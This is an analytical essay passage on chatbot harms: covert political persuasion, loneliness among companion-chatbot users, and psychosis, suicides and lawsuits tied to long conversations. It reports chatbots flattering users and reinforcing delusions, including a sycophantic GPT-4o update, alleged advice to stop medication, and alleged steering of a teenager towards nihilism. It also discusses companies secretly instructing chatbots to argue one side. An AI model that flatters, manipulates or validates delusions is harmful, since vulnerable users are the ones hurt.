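Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. In experiments of this kind with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*).

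The American midterm elections of 2026 support the view that attention is the main obstacle. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News) reports that one firm sent more than 3 million text messages for campaigns, which led to about 35,000 conversations between voters and its AI. Even if these conversations had been as effective as the open one in the experiment, they would have changed about 7,000 people's answers, or roughly a quarter of one percent of recipients if every text went to a different voter. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once a campaign has paid to reach people, which is cheaper than the $100 for traditional methods, but not dramatically so.

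In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) goes further and argues that AI persuasion has had no visible effect outside experiments. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms, yet the Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. This is reasonable evidence against those advertisements having a large effect, but a one-point effect can't be detected in an election where the polls are off by four points. Tadepalli's examples also concern campaigns and foreign propagandists, who have to win people's attention before they can persuade them.

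Popular chatbots already have that attention. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If a covert chatbot with 100 million users changed the answers of 1% of them, that would be a million people. One percentage point is also not small in politics. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the election studies, puts the effect of political advertising on votes at less than one percentage point and notes that such shifts can matter a great deal in close races.

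These totals depend on several uncertain assumptions. The experiment measured opinions on a policy, and votes are harder to change. If a third of voters used the chatbot, a one-point effect on them would shift the overall result by a third of a point. Rival chatbots might argue for different sides, and people would hear opposing views elsewhere. Most importantly, the chatbot in the experiment was instructed to argue, and models without such an instruction have shown no detectable effect so far.

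The sceptics therefore seem right about ordinary chatbot use. The other reading is more convincing when a company, or someone with access to its systems, deliberately makes a popular chatbot argue for one side. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) point out in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* that companies have a growing financial incentive to build commercial influence into chatbots' replies, and the same techniques could serve a political aim. Tracking changes in opinion would reveal this very slowly, if at all. People would be more likely to discover it by finding the instruction itself, which employees could read and report, or by asking the chatbot about the right topic and noticing the slant.

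## Loneliness and dependence among users of companion chatbots

A companion chatbot might make its users lonelier simply because it is easier to talk to than other people. In that case there would be no instruction for somebody to find and report, unlike when a chatbot is instructed to argue covertly for one side.

Companion chatbots are those that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika is designed for this, but many people use a general assistant such as ChatGPT in the same way. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, which found that 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. About 4% did so every day.

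### Comfort now and less contact later

Suppose someone who feels lonely most evenings starts talking to a chatbot instead of ringing a friend. The chatbot answers at once and the user owes it nothing in return, so the user feels better that night. The friend hears from the user less often and stops suggesting plans. Some months later, the user has fewer people to ring, and the chatbot is the easiest company left. Researchers call this displacement. In Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, Talayeh Aledavood, who worked on a study of Replika, says that such effortless support makes human relationships seem more demanding by comparison.

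If this is right, a user can be satisfied today and worse off in six months. In the gym example, the first recorded sign was a member's complaint, but the lonely user has nothing to complain about and would probably rate every conversation highly.

Talking to a chatbot might also do lasting good, because people can use it to practise conversations with other people. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an experiment by psychologist Elizabeth Dunn and her colleagues, who asked participants to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who prepared for it with an AI were more likely to have it than those who used the AI for something unrelated.

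### Why users would be lonelier anyway

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) is a Stanford survey of 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. (*Nature Human Behaviour* published it in 2026 as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*.) People who used the service mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing (coefficient −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The association was stronger among those who used the chatbots intensively or told them a lot about themselves. But intensive users who felt proud of their use or found it meaningful had high wellbeing, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026).

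The researchers surveyed each person once, so they couldn't tell whether the chatbots had lowered anyone's wellbeing or unhappy people had turned to chatbots. This is the main obstacle to attributing harm to the chatbots. Users can be much more likely to be lonely than non-users even if the chatbots have no effect. For example, suppose 200 of the 1,000 people in a town are lonely. If 30% of the lonely people and 10% of the others used a companion chatbot, 60 of the 140 users (43%) would be lonely, compared with 140 of the 860 non-users (16%).

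The same selection can hide a benefit. If 20 of the 60 lonely users stopped being lonely because of the chatbot, 29% of users would remain lonely, and the chatbot would still look harmful in a survey.

### Trials of one to four weeks

Researchers can remove this bias by randomly assigning people to talk to the chatbot or not. The shortest studies mostly measure the immediate comfort of a conversation. In a week-long study reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt about a fifth less lonely just after a conversation than just before it. Loneliness also declined over the week in the control group, possibly because participants took the daily check-ins as a sign that somebody cared.

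UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which 296 first-semester students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, chatted with a supportive AI or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with the AI reduced loneliness no more than writing in the journal did.

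*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had 183 people either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games every day for three weeks. It found that the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people, although a trial this small could detect only fairly large effects. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot when the researchers checked four weeks later.

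Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with 981 people, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked everyone to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person a type of chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or free choice). They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms the user.

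The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four measures, although an earlier version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had reported small differences between conditions. But people who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whichever condition they were in. In the earlier version, daily use was most strongly linked to emotional dependence, with a coefficient of 0.10 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.03 for loneliness on a four-point scale.

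The result for heavy users doesn't establish that talking to the chatbot more made them lonelier, because the researchers randomised the type of chatbot but let participants decide how long to talk. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but a bad month could have made someone lonelier and led them to talk to the chatbot more. There was also no group without a chatbot, so the slight falls in average loneliness and in contact with other people over the four weeks could both have come from the time of year.

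The trial could also have missed harm. Use that counted as "heavy" in the trial was light by the standards of companion apps. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28. The researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so any dependence that developed in the first few days was included in the baseline.

Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot's personality more precisely by altering the internal workings of an open model, Llama 3.1. They produced five versions whose manner ranged from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They asked 2,028 participants to each talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had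 shrunk to 4 points.

Attachment, by contrast, increased, with people reporting more sadness each week when the conversations ended. The increase was steeper with the warm versions. People who had used a warm version were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Psychologists distinguish liking from wanting, and in addiction people can want more of something while enjoying it less. The moderately warm version produced the most attachment, and by the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that version.

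After four weeks, the warm versions had not changed people's mental health compared with the cold ones. For emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing), the estimated difference was zero, with a margin of 0.05 standard deviations either way. People assigned to talk about personal matters ended up slightly worse, by 0.06 standard deviations, than those assigned to discuss politics. In a non-randomised comparison with a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once, the personal group had not changed and the political group had improved, so the personal conversations may have failed to help rather than caused harm.

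Trials like these can't show what happens after six months. The eight-week persuasion experiment shows that longer trials are feasible, but it would be hard to justify assigning lonely people to spend hours with a chatbot every day for a year. Researchers could more easily defend a trial that randomly assigned some existing heavy users to limit their use.

### Following the same users for a year

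Repeated surveys of the same people can show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia every four months for 12 months. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People whose social use had increased also tended to feel more isolated four months later. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 979 people completed all four surveys and 466 completed three, so about a third completed only one or two.

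The researchers found that chatbots increase loneliness when they measured it with a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use did not significantly predict a decline, but feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use. Dunn explains the difference by saying that the broader measure captures a stable self-image, which a chatbot would not quickly change. The single question may also have produced a chance result, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory. The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier.

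Even if chatbot use clearly rises before loneliness does, it may not be the cause. Suppose someone's circle of friends drifts apart over a year. That person might turn to a chatbot in the first few months and feel the full isolation only later, even though the chatbot didn't cause it. Folk and Dunn asked about major events such as breakups and moving house, and found that these did not lead to more chatbot use. This counts against the simplest explanations in which a life event causes both the chatbot use and the loneliness, but friendships that fade slowly would not appear on a list of major events.

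*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) resurveyed Character.AI users about a year after a first survey. Of the original 1,182 people, 439 responded, a dropout rate of 62.9%. Most of the others had left Prolific, the website used to recruit them, possibly for reasons unrelated to chatbots. However, heavier users and people with higher wellbeing at the start were less likely to respond again. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction can't account for reasons for dropping out that they didn't measure.

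People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and this continued use was associated with lower wellbeing, even after the researchers adjusted for wellbeing in the first survey. They estimated that someone whose early use was one standard deviation above average would score about 0.03 standard deviations lower on wellbeing a year later because of continued use. This difference is about as small as the covert chatbot's effect on political views.

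Zhang and colleagues also tested directly whether chatbot use displaces time with other people. At the follow-up, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person (a standardised coefficient of −0.17), and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. But the researchers measured in-person contact only at the follow-up, so they couldn't tell whether it had fallen since the first survey. The more intensive users may have had little company all along and turned to chatbots because of it.

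### Comparing Replika users with similar people

In the longest study, *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identified 3,451 Reddit users who had written about "my Replika" or "my Rep". They collected everything these users had posted in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. They then looked for Reddit users with similar posting habits, vocabulary and signs of distress in the first of those two years. These matches came from three comparison groups, who posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, voice assistants such as Alexa, or neither. The researchers found close enough matches for 1,984 of the Replika users.

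The researchers then compared how much each group had changed, a method called difference in differences. If signs of loneliness rise by three points among Replika users and by one point among similar people, the estimated effect is two points. The subtraction removes any constant difference between the groups, such as Replika users having always been lonelier.

The share of Replika users' posts showing signs of loneliness rose by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points relative to the comparison groups, and the share showing signs of suicidal thoughts rose by 0.6 to 1.4 points. Signs of depression and stress also increased. The users wrote more about relationships with other people too, which may be positive. In separate interviews with 18 users of AI companions, many described emotional support, and some had rehearsed difficult conversations.

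Subtraction can't remove the effects of other changes that happen when someone starts using a chatbot. The people interviewed had often started while lonely or grieving, or after a breakup. A breakup in March could lead someone to start using Replika in April and write sad posts all summer. Joining a Replika forum also gives people a new place to write about loneliness, which could increase such posts even if they feel no worse.

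In the raw data, signs of loneliness among the Replika users hardly changed from one year to the next, while in the comparison groups they fell considerably. The estimated harm therefore depends on the assumption that Replika users would otherwise have improved as well. That assumption may be wrong, because matching on distress selects ordinary Reddit users who had an unusually bad first year and are likely to have a more typical one next. People who are lonely for long periods would not recover in the same way.

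The year-long studies suggest harm, but the four-week trials don't. The trials may have been too short, or ten minutes a day may be too little to displace friendships. Loneliness may also explain most of the heavy use, and the chatbots may have little effect. Even the best trial, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations, can't rule out an effect as small as the 0.03 in the Character.AI study.

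### What companies could have seen earlier

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Snapchat launched its chatbot, My AI, in 2023, and it has since gained more than 150 million users, according to AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*. The main findings on loneliness and dependence came years later.

| Study | First public | Time since ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
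| Fang and colleagues, earlier version | March 2025 | 2 years 4 months |
| *The Rise of AI Companions* | June 2025 | about 2 years 6 months |
| Kirk and colleagues | December 2025 | about 3 years |
| Folk and Dunn | March 2026 | 3 years 4 months |
| Zhang and colleagues | September 2026 | about 3 years 10 months |

Replika is older. It launched in 2017, so Yuan and colleagues' study came about eight years later.

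Almost half of the delay in the follow-up study of Character.AI users was avoidable. Zhang and colleagues began their first survey in September 2024, about 22 months after ChatGPT's release. The two surveys took another 20 months, because people joined over the course of a year and the researchers had to wait about a year before surveying each of them again. Analysis and writing took roughly four months. A company that started the same study on the day ChatGPT came out could have had the results by the end of 2024.

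Companies can also study conversations that outside researchers can't see. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI and MIT researchers used automatic classifiers to look for emotional content in ChatGPT conversations. Most sampled users had neutral or practical conversations, but a small group of very heavy users often showed emotional cues. OpenAI could have looked for such a group much earlier.

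Conversations can also reveal uses that people don't report. In the Stanford survey, just under 12% of Character.AI users named companionship as their main motive. Some participants donated their chats, and they sought emotional or social support in more than 80% of those sessions. Character.AI has every user's chats, so it could measure this without relying on volunteers, who may not be typical.

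Usage data alone can mislead a company, because a lonely user who talks for longer looks like a satisfied customer. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with the text version, which a product team might see as success. Early ratings can also mislead. Kirk and colleagues warn that developers who train models on people's reactions to single conversations will overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot in the long run. A company that tracked each user's ratings over time could have seen them fall within a month.

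To detect loneliness, however, a company has to ask users about their lives outside the chat. As with slow persuasion, it would have to randomly assign users to different versions of the chatbot and survey them months later about loneliness and time with friends.

### How large the damage might be

Nobody has established how many people companion chatbots have made lonelier. The average effects estimated over a year are small, and a simple two-group trial would need about 17,400 people per group to confirm an effect of 0.03 standard deviations. A small average effect could still include serious harm to a few heavy users. Dunn says it remains unknown whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people. The suicides, psychosis and lawsuits linked to chatbots are individual cases, which require a different kind of evidence.

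Kirk and colleagues give a rough idea of how many users might become dependent. They classified 23% of their participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. That figure means little by itself, because sorting people by whether two ratings rose or fell will put some in every category by chance. A more informative comparison is between randomly assigned groups, where about one more person showed this pattern for every 23 given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. The pattern is not a diagnosis, and the participants' mental health had not measurably worsened.

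Companion chatbots may also harm people who never use them. Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone spends less time with friends and family, the friends and family lose company too. A survey of users can't measure this loss.

Incident databases can't supply a reliable total either. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Companions Linked to Increased Loneliness and Poorer Well-Being*, classifies the Stanford survey as an incident in which chatbots directly led to psychological harm. An AI wrote the explanation for this classification, and a one-time survey can't show that chatbots caused the harm.

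The harm, if real, may also continue after a company fixes its chatbot. The company can make the chatbot less warm overnight, but users would still have to rebuild friendships that lapsed a year earlier. About a quarter of the people who answered the second Character.AI survey had stopped using the chatbots by then. The researchers counted their use as zero and did not report whether those people had become less lonely.

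## Delusions and self-harm after long chatbot conversations

Loneliness among chatbot users shows up, if at all, as a small change in an average. Delusions and suicide are far more severe, and the person's family or doctor often notices the crisis quickly. But linking the crisis to a chatbot has taken months, and proving the link is harder.

Journalists call the delusional cases "AI psychosis", which is not an official diagnosis. In psychosis, a person loses touch with reality and may have delusions, which are false beliefs that persist despite strong evidence against them. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that the danger arises when a vulnerable user meets a chatbot prone to errors and to sycophancy, meaning that it flatters users and agrees with them. Suppose someone who has hardly slept for a week suspects that a song on the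 radio contains a message. A friend would probably disagree, but a sycophantic chatbot might help work out what the message means, and so help turn the suspicion into a theory overnight. According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a minority of users seem to drift like this over days or weeks, rarely with a single tipping point.

### From the first warning to hospital records

In August 2023, before any case had been verified, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published the first psychiatric warning that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis. His editorial had to use imagined examples. Dolan (2025) reports in *ChatGPT psychosis?* that users, relatives and journalists later wrote to Østergaard about similar episodes. Between May and June 2025, the editorial's monthly views rose from about 100 to more than 1,300.

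| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| August 2023 | Østergaard publishes his warning |
| May 2024 | OpenAI releases the model GPT-4o |
| October 2024 | A mother sues Character.AI over her son's death |
| April 2025 | OpenAI releases a sycophantic update to GPT-4o and withdraws it within days |
| May–June 2025 | News coverage of chatbot delusions surges |
| August 2025 | A San Francisco psychiatrist reports a dozen hospitalised patients, and parents sue OpenAI over their son's death |
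| October 2025 | OpenAI estimates how many users show signs of a crisis |
| Late 2025 | Doctors in San Francisco publish a detailed case report |
| October 2026 | Researchers at Vanderbilt University publish a search of 215,712 patients' records |

About two years passed between the warning and the first reports from clinics. People may have been falling ill throughout without anyone suspecting a chatbot, or there may have been few cases until more people used chatbots for hours at a time. Doctors and families also learn from news coverage what to look for, so reports can increase even if cases don't. Coverage surged in spring 2025, just after the sycophantic update, which makes it especially hard to tell whether cases increased or people only noticed more of them.

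Even doctors already treating a patient may not learn about the patient's chatbot use for weeks. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed medication. After six weeks he had improved little, and his parents reported that he had become more secretive. By then he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, points out that some patients mention using one but not what they tell it, so asking about chatbots may not be enough.

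### The update that users noticed within days

People noticed the sycophantic update to GPT-4o much faster. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Detection therefore took about three days, and the repair took roughly two more.

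ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. They could compare its tone with the previous week's, and many posted examples. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions widespread reports that the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions.

OpenAI could have stopped the update before its release. Some of its expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, though none of them measured sycophancy, and a small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted these results over its testers and later called that decision wrong. The training may also have encouraged sycophancy, since the update gave new weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to reward answers that agree with them.

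The quick withdrawal fixed the chatbot's tone, but it didn't show whether the update had harmed anyone. People are unlikely to complain about a chatbot that has confirmed their delusions. Dolan recounts the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant who talked to ChatGPT for up to 16 hours a day before realising something was wrong. ChatGPT had allegedly told him that he was one of a group of special souls and encouraged him to stop taking his medication.

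Withdrawing the update also restored a model that people would later blame for deaths. Families link GPT-4o to two of the deaths that led to the suits discussed below. One happened on 11 April 2025, before the update's release, and the other on 31 May 2025, after its withdrawal. OpenAI didn't retire GPT-4o until February 2026, according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*. If the model's ordinary behaviour was harmful, users were exposed to it for 21 months rather than five days.

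### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania (extreme energy and elation, often with little sleep). About 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15%, including some of the same people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, who reviewed press reports of AI psychosis, cite 800 million weekly users. At that scale, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million.

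These figures count people in distress, whatever the cause. Roughly one person in 300 has schizophrenia, so a service with 800 million users would have many users with psychosis even if it never harmed anyone. The estimates can't show whether ChatGPT increases the number of people in distress without a baseline rate for the same people.

The estimates could also be far off in either direction. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If 0.01% of users showed signs of psychosis and the system wrongly flagged 0.06% of the others, OpenAI would measure about 0.07%. But the system can't count people who never mention their symptoms, so the estimates could also be too low.

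OpenAI published the estimates alongside changes to ChatGPT. It reported that responses falling short of its own standards had become 65% to 80% less common, depending on the type of conversation. In difficult conversations, clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, although they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Better answers probably reduce the risk, but OpenAI did not measure whether fewer users came to harm.

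### What psychiatric records show

Hospital records include a doctor's judgement of whether somebody was ill, which OpenAI lacks. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". The researchers found 38 patients whose illness a chatbot seemed to have made worse. Eleven of these cases mainly involved delusions and six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Another 32 patients seemed to have used chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms.

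The Vanderbilt researchers ran a similar search from December 2022 to April 2026. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), they classified 28 of 215,712 patients (0.013%) as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. The Danish rate for delusions alone was about 0.02%. Both figures are probably too low because doctors didn't routinely ask about chatbots and many patients would not have mentioned them.

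The earlier version of the study, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, includes two groups to compare with the 28 cases. Seventeen other psychotic patients had used AI without apparent harm, and another 28 had delusions about AI but no record of talking to an AI. People have long had delusions about radio and television, so a delusion about AI doesn't show that a chatbot had any part in it.

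Twenty-four of the 28 patients came to the hospital after the release of GPT-4o, and the researchers note the model's documented sycophancy. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4o had been out for 57% of the period they searched, so about 16 cases would have fallen after its release at a steady rate. ChatGPT use also grew enormously over those years, and staff became more likely to record patients' use of it. These trends could easily account for the other eight cases.

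John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, doubts that there has been a surge. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), he says he expected a wave of patients after reading the news, but it never came. He warns that press reports may leave out relevant history, such as schizophrenia in the family. But Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, said in August 2025 that he had seen a dozen people hospitalised after losing touch with reality because of AI, according to Health Journalism Glossary's *AI Psychosis*. Both accounts can be right. Vanderbilt's 28 cases work out at fewer than one a month across a large medical centre, so many psychiatrists would rarely see one.

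The deeper disagreement is about whether chatbots make people ill or attract people who are already becoming ill. Torous and colleagues distinguish four roles. A chatbot can set off delusions (catalyst), strengthen existing ones (amplifier), help develop them (co-author) or be their subject (object). The Vanderbilt researchers used these categories and rated the chatbot as an amplifier in 64% of their cases, an object in 21% and a catalyst in only a few.

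But 61% of the patients were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI without using it. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, says this is because people in the early stages find their experiences confusing and badly want answers. If so, the illness begins before the long conversations, and the chatbot makes it worse. Staying up all night with a chatbot can also be an early symptom of mania. But lost sleep can also push a predisposed person into psychosis, as Torous points out, so the chatbot might do harm just by keeping someone awake.

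Østergaard believes that chatbots cause harm but wants the link tested, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. He has proposed case reports, interviews and controlled experiments that vary how readily a chatbot agrees. The evidence so far that chatbots can worsen psychosis seems fairly good, because several groups of doctors have described the same pattern. The evidence that they cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well is much weaker. The distinction may matter little to patients, since worsening a mild episode into a severe one is also a serious harm.

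### How long a population signal would take

Case reports can't show whether chatbots have made psychosis more common. That requires counting cases among users and comparing the count with a baseline rate. A worked example, in which all the figures are assumptions, shows how long this might take.

Suppose that without the chatbot, 30 in every 100,000 people would develop an illness each year, which is roughly the rate for first episodes of psychosis. The chatbot raises this by 20%, to 36. A health authority that follows a million users therefore expects 300 cases a year and gets 360.

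Counts of rare events vary by chance, with a standard deviation close to the square root of the expected number. After *t* years, the authority expects 300*t* cases, give or take √(300*t*), and finds 60*t* extra ones. The size of the signal, in standard deviations, is

60*t*/√(300*t*) ≈ 3.46√*t*

Because an authority would check many illnesses repeatedly, it might wait for a signal of three standard deviations before raising an alarm. The signal reaches that level when *t* is 0.75, or nine months. With 100,000 users, we would expect a tenth as many cases, so the same signal would take ten times as long, or seven and a half years.

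| Users followed | True increase | Time to the signal | Extra cases among them by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 50% | about 6 weeks | 18 |
| 1,000,000 | 20% | 9 months | 45 |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 3 years | 90 |
| 100,000 | 20% | 7.5 years | 45 |

The last column depends only on the size of the increase. If the chatbot raises the rate by a fraction *r*, the signal reaches three standard deviations when the expected count is 9/*r*², and by then there have been 9/*r* extra cases among the people followed. Following more people doesn't change that number, but it shortens the wait, so fewer extra cases occur among all users before detection. If the chatbot has 100 million users and the authority follows only 100,000 of them, about 45,000 extra people will have fallen ill after seven and a half years.

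Real surveillance would be slower. The average count reaches the threshold at nine months, so the authority has only about an even chance of seeing the signal by then. It needs about 15 months for an 80% chance. Reporting delays add more time. If a searchable record appears six months after an illness starts, the nine-month signal arrives after 15 months, and the extra cases by then rise from 45 to 75.

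An uncertain baseline hinders detection more than either. The calculation assumes that the authority knows the rate of 30 exactly, but chatbot users may differ from other people. If the authority set the baseline at 25 when the true rate was 30, the error would look exactly like a 20% effect. If the estimate has a standard error of 5%, the signal takes about 21 months to detect. If the standard error is 10%, the signal never exceeds two standard deviations, however long the authority waits, because making the baseline more certain requires a better comparison group, not more cases.

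With ChatGPT's 500 million users, the same arithmetic gives a signal in about half a day. The obstacle is that the diagnoses are in hospital records, separate from OpenAI's records of the conversations. Linking the two would require users' consent and strong protection for very private data. I think such a study would be worth doing, even if only among volunteers, because searching doctors' notes for the word "ChatGPT" can't establish a rate.

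### Why a raised rate cannot settle one case

Even a perfect population study would leave a court with a difficulty. The relative risk is the rate among users divided by the baseline rate, here 36/30, or 1.2. The share of users' cases that are in excess of the baseline is

(1.2 − 1)/1.2 ≈ 17%

This is the one-in-six chance from the earlier example with 12 harmed users, and it may again be too low if the chatbot made some people ill sooner. In most civil cases, the person suing has to show a probability above 50% that the defendant caused the harm. This formula gives a share above 50% only if the relative risk is above 2. A chatbot that made psychosis 20% more common could harm thousands of people, but none of them could win a case with that figure alone.

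An average may hide a much higher risk for some users. Suppose the whole 20% increase in risk comes from the 5% of users who talk to the chatbot for hours every night, and their risk is five times the baseline. The average relative risk is still 1.2, but the chatbot causes 80% of the cases among these heavy users and none of the cases among the others. Evidence of how a particular person used the chatbot could therefore greatly change the estimated probability that it caused their illness. That evidence would have to rule out that the illness had already begun and was keeping the person up all night.

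*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) reports the case of a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Doctors in San Francisco had unusually good evidence in this case because they obtained detailed logs of her conversations with GPT-4o (Live Science, *Diagnostic dilemma*). According to Joseph Pierre, the logs showed no trace of the belief before one sleepless night of intense use. The chatbot at first replied that it could not replace her brother, but later that night it mentioned tools for "digital resurrection" and told her that she wasn't crazy.

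The logs made it possible to date the start of the delusion to within hours, which would hardly be possible from a patient's memory. They could not show what would have happened without the chatbot. The woman had recently worked a 36-hour shift, was grieving and took stimulants for an attention disorder. Paul Appelbaum, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told Live Science that it may be hard to tell in an individual case whether a chatbot triggered an episode or amplified one already emerging.

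### Lawsuits over deaths

Families have begun to sue chatbot companies over the deaths of their children. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026) reports a suit by the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an accidental overdose after asking ChatGPT about drug use. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) covers a suit over another suicide.

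| Case | Company | Death | Suit | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia | Character.AI | 28 February 2024 | 22 October 2024 | 237 days |
| Raine | OpenAI | 11 April 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 137 days |
| Nelson | OpenAI | 31 May 2025 | 12 May 2026 | 346 days |
| Habib | OpenAI | 22 April 2026 | by 16 October 2026 | at most 177 days |

These intervals are upper limits on the time to public attribution, because a family may speak to a journalist before it sues. Each interval also includes time spent on legal work, so the families suspected the chatbot before they sued. The table omits deaths that no family has connected with a chatbot, and the delay for those deaths is still growing. The intervals are long compared with the three days it took to recognise the sycophantic update, but much shorter than the seven and a half years in the surveillance example. A single case can become public quickly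 because its evidence is all in one place.

Most of the evidence in these cases is in chat transcripts. The company has a copy on its servers, and users can usually read the transcripts in their accounts unless they have deleted them. If the user dies, relatives can read them only if they can get into the user's phone or account. Otherwise they have to ask the company or get a court order, which they may never think to do if they didn't know about the chatbot.

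In the Habib case, the family's account covers almost three years of chats. LBCI reports that Mathias had used ChatGPT occasionally, for homework and hobbies, until he began to ask about Stoic philosophy in January 2026. The family alleges that over the next three months the chatbot steered him towards nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about life and death. On 30 March he asked it directly about ending his life, and he died 23 days later. His parents say nobody warned them. They also say the police found no history of mental illness and identified his long philosophical conversations with the AI as a contributing factor. These are the family's allegations, and a transcript is stronger evidence of when the chats took place than of whether they caused his death.

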